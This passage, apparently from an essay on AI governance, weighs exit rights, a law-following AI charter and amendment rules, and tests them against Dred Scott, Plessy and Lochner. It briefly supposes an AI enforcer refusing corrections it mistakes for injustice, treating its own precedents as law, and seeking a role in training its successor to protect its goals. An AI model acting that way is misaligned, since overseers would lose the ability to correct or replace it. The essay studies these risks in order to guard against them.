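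Those who benefited from the old rule tried to stop workers from leaving. In 1920 the historian Emmett Scott reported that Macon, Georgia, had required agents who recruited workers for northern employers to buy a $25,000 licence and get recommendations from dozens of local ministers, manufacturers and other businessmen. These requirements were effectively a barrier to leaving, and a single enforcer would decide whether to allow such barriers. If its test of consent were wrong, the right to leave would fail in the cases where people most needed it.

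Leaving a community also does not free a person from the enforcer. Someone who moves from a commune with a high exit fee to one without a fee still lives under the same enforcer's interpretation of the rules. To make exit a check on the enforcer, designers would have to put part of the exit process under someone else's control, for instance by giving a separate human organization the money and transport to help anyone who asks to leave.

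Comparing communities is useful even if few people move between them, because communities with different exit fees produce the kind of independent evidence that Cohen and colleagues think a group of models needs. An enforcer could preserve this evidence by letting communities keep different rules wherever the right answer is disputed. People living under the worse rule would be worse off while others learned from their experience. That may be acceptable when the rule sets the size of a fee, but it is much harder to accept when the rule governs the treatment of children.

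### A charter that people keep revising

Designers might instead make the enforcer follow rules that people continue to change. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* for designing AI systems to follow human law and its methods of interpretation. One of their reasons is that legislatures amend and repeal laws and courts reinterpret them, so the rules the AI follows are updated "automatically". People could then change a law-following AI's conduct by changing the law, without having to persuade the AI that its old values were wrong.

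This approach is attractive because turnover among humans would substitute for turnover in the AI. New voters, legislators and judges would continue to arrive, and an AI that lasted a thousand years would follow each generation's law in turn. Kolt and colleagues also think that law made through public, accountable procedures is more legitimate than rules written by a company. They present legal compliance as a minimum standard that leaves room for other ethical safeguards.

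Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law usually reacts slowly to new technology, and that engineers would have to make sure an AI really took in each change in the law. They also acknowledge that some laws are monstrous. They say a well-designed AI would clearly refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and suggest international human rights as one possible guide. But an AI that can refuse to follow a law needs its own standard for refusing, and that standard would not update when the law did. An AI that refused too rarely would have returned people to slavery in 1857, while one that refused too often could reject a correction that it mistook for an injustice.

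The proposal also assumes that someone other than the AI has final authority over what the law means. A single enforcer would both interpret and follow the rules, so "obey the law" could come to mean "obey your own precedents". Updates would be automatic only if human legislators or judges could replace both the text of a rule and the enforcer's interpretation of it.

The people who write a charter may also depend on the system it governs. According to a passage that Kolt quotes from Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude models in many cases "provided first-draft text for the authors". Anthropic's employees could edit or reject these drafts, so the passage does not show that the drafts changed what the document requires. Consulting the models may well have exposed problems that people had missed. But a first draft often determines which questions its editors consider, so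 a successor trained on the result could inherit its predecessor's assumptions without anyone having decided to pass them on.

Human courts have a mild version of this problem, as when a retiring justice's former law clerk takes over the seat. But the clerk has had other teachers, reads the newspapers and may change over a career. To get similarly fresh views from a successor model, developers could keep the old model out of the drafting, or have people write their own draft before they see the model's. They could also let the old model give evidence about what has worked, as an outgoing official might, but give it no role in choosing or training its replacement. An enforcer that wanted to protect its goals would have a strong reason to seek that role.

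A charter also needs a rule for how it can be amended. If a simple majority of communities can amend it, most of them could agree to abolish the right to leave. If amendments must be unanimous, a single community that benefits from a bad rule can block its repeal forever. Designers could make some parts harder to change than others, and might require a larger majority to weaken the right to leave than to strengthen it. That would be a form of lock-in, chosen because people who can still leave are better placed to escape other mistakes.

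### What the substitutes could have done about three bad rulings

The histories of *Dred Scott*, *Plessy* and *Lochner* allow a rough test of the possible substitutes. The dates and votes are on record, but the entries for what might have happened are guesses.

| Substitute | *Dred Scott* (1857) | *Plessy* (1896) | *Lochner* (1905) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override by an ordinary vote of Congress | Unlikely until southern members left in 1861 | Unlikely before the 1960s | Plausible, since legislatures kept passing such laws | Majorities can undo good rulings too |
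| Review every 19 years | First review in 1876, too late to matter | Reviews in 1915, 1934 and 1953 | Reviews in 1924 and 1943 | Unsettled plans and some sound rulings lost |
| Human review of split rulings | Two dissents would have triggered it | One dissent would have triggered it | Four dissents would have triggered it | Delay, and false confidence in unanimous rulings |
| Several enforcers | Free states could have rejected it | Segregation would have lasted in the South | States could have kept their own limits on hours | Disputes that nobody can settle |
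| A charter revised by everyone under it | Possible, if enslaved people had a say | Doubtful, since most voters accepted segregation | Likely | Deadlock, or the errors of the majority |

Scheduled review would not have corrected any of the three rulings sooner unless it had also brought in different reviewers. On a 19-year schedule, *Lochner* would have been reviewed in 1924, a year after the justices revived its reasoning in *Adkins*. The justices reviewing *Plessy* in 1915 would have included the last member of its majority still on the Court, by then chief justice, and the unanimous decision of 1927 suggests that those reviewing it in 1934 would also have upheld it. By the next review, in 1953, *Brown* was already before the Court.

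*Lochner* would have been the easiest to correct, because many voters and legislators disagreed with the Court and needed only a way to overrule it. *Plessy* would have been the hardest. The judges, most of Congress and most of the white public accepted segregation, so letting any of them decide the question would have changed little. Ordinary overrides might even have harmed the eventual correction, *Brown*. About a fifth of the members of Congress signed a manifesto against *Brown* in 1956, which was far from a majority, but several southern states would have ended *Brown* there at once if they had had the power to override it locally.

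People who suffered under *Plessy* had the fresh view that the judges lacked, but Black Americans made up only about an eighth of the population, so an equal vote would not have been enough for them to change the rule. A veto for every substantial group would have been enough, but it would also have protected the wrong people. John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and leading defender of slavery, proposed such a veto before the Civil War so that the South could block laws it opposed. The rights to leave and to demand a new hearing before people who had taken no part in the ruling are narrower and would have been safer. Homer Plessy could have used both, but slaveholders would have gained little from them because the people they enslaved could have used them too.
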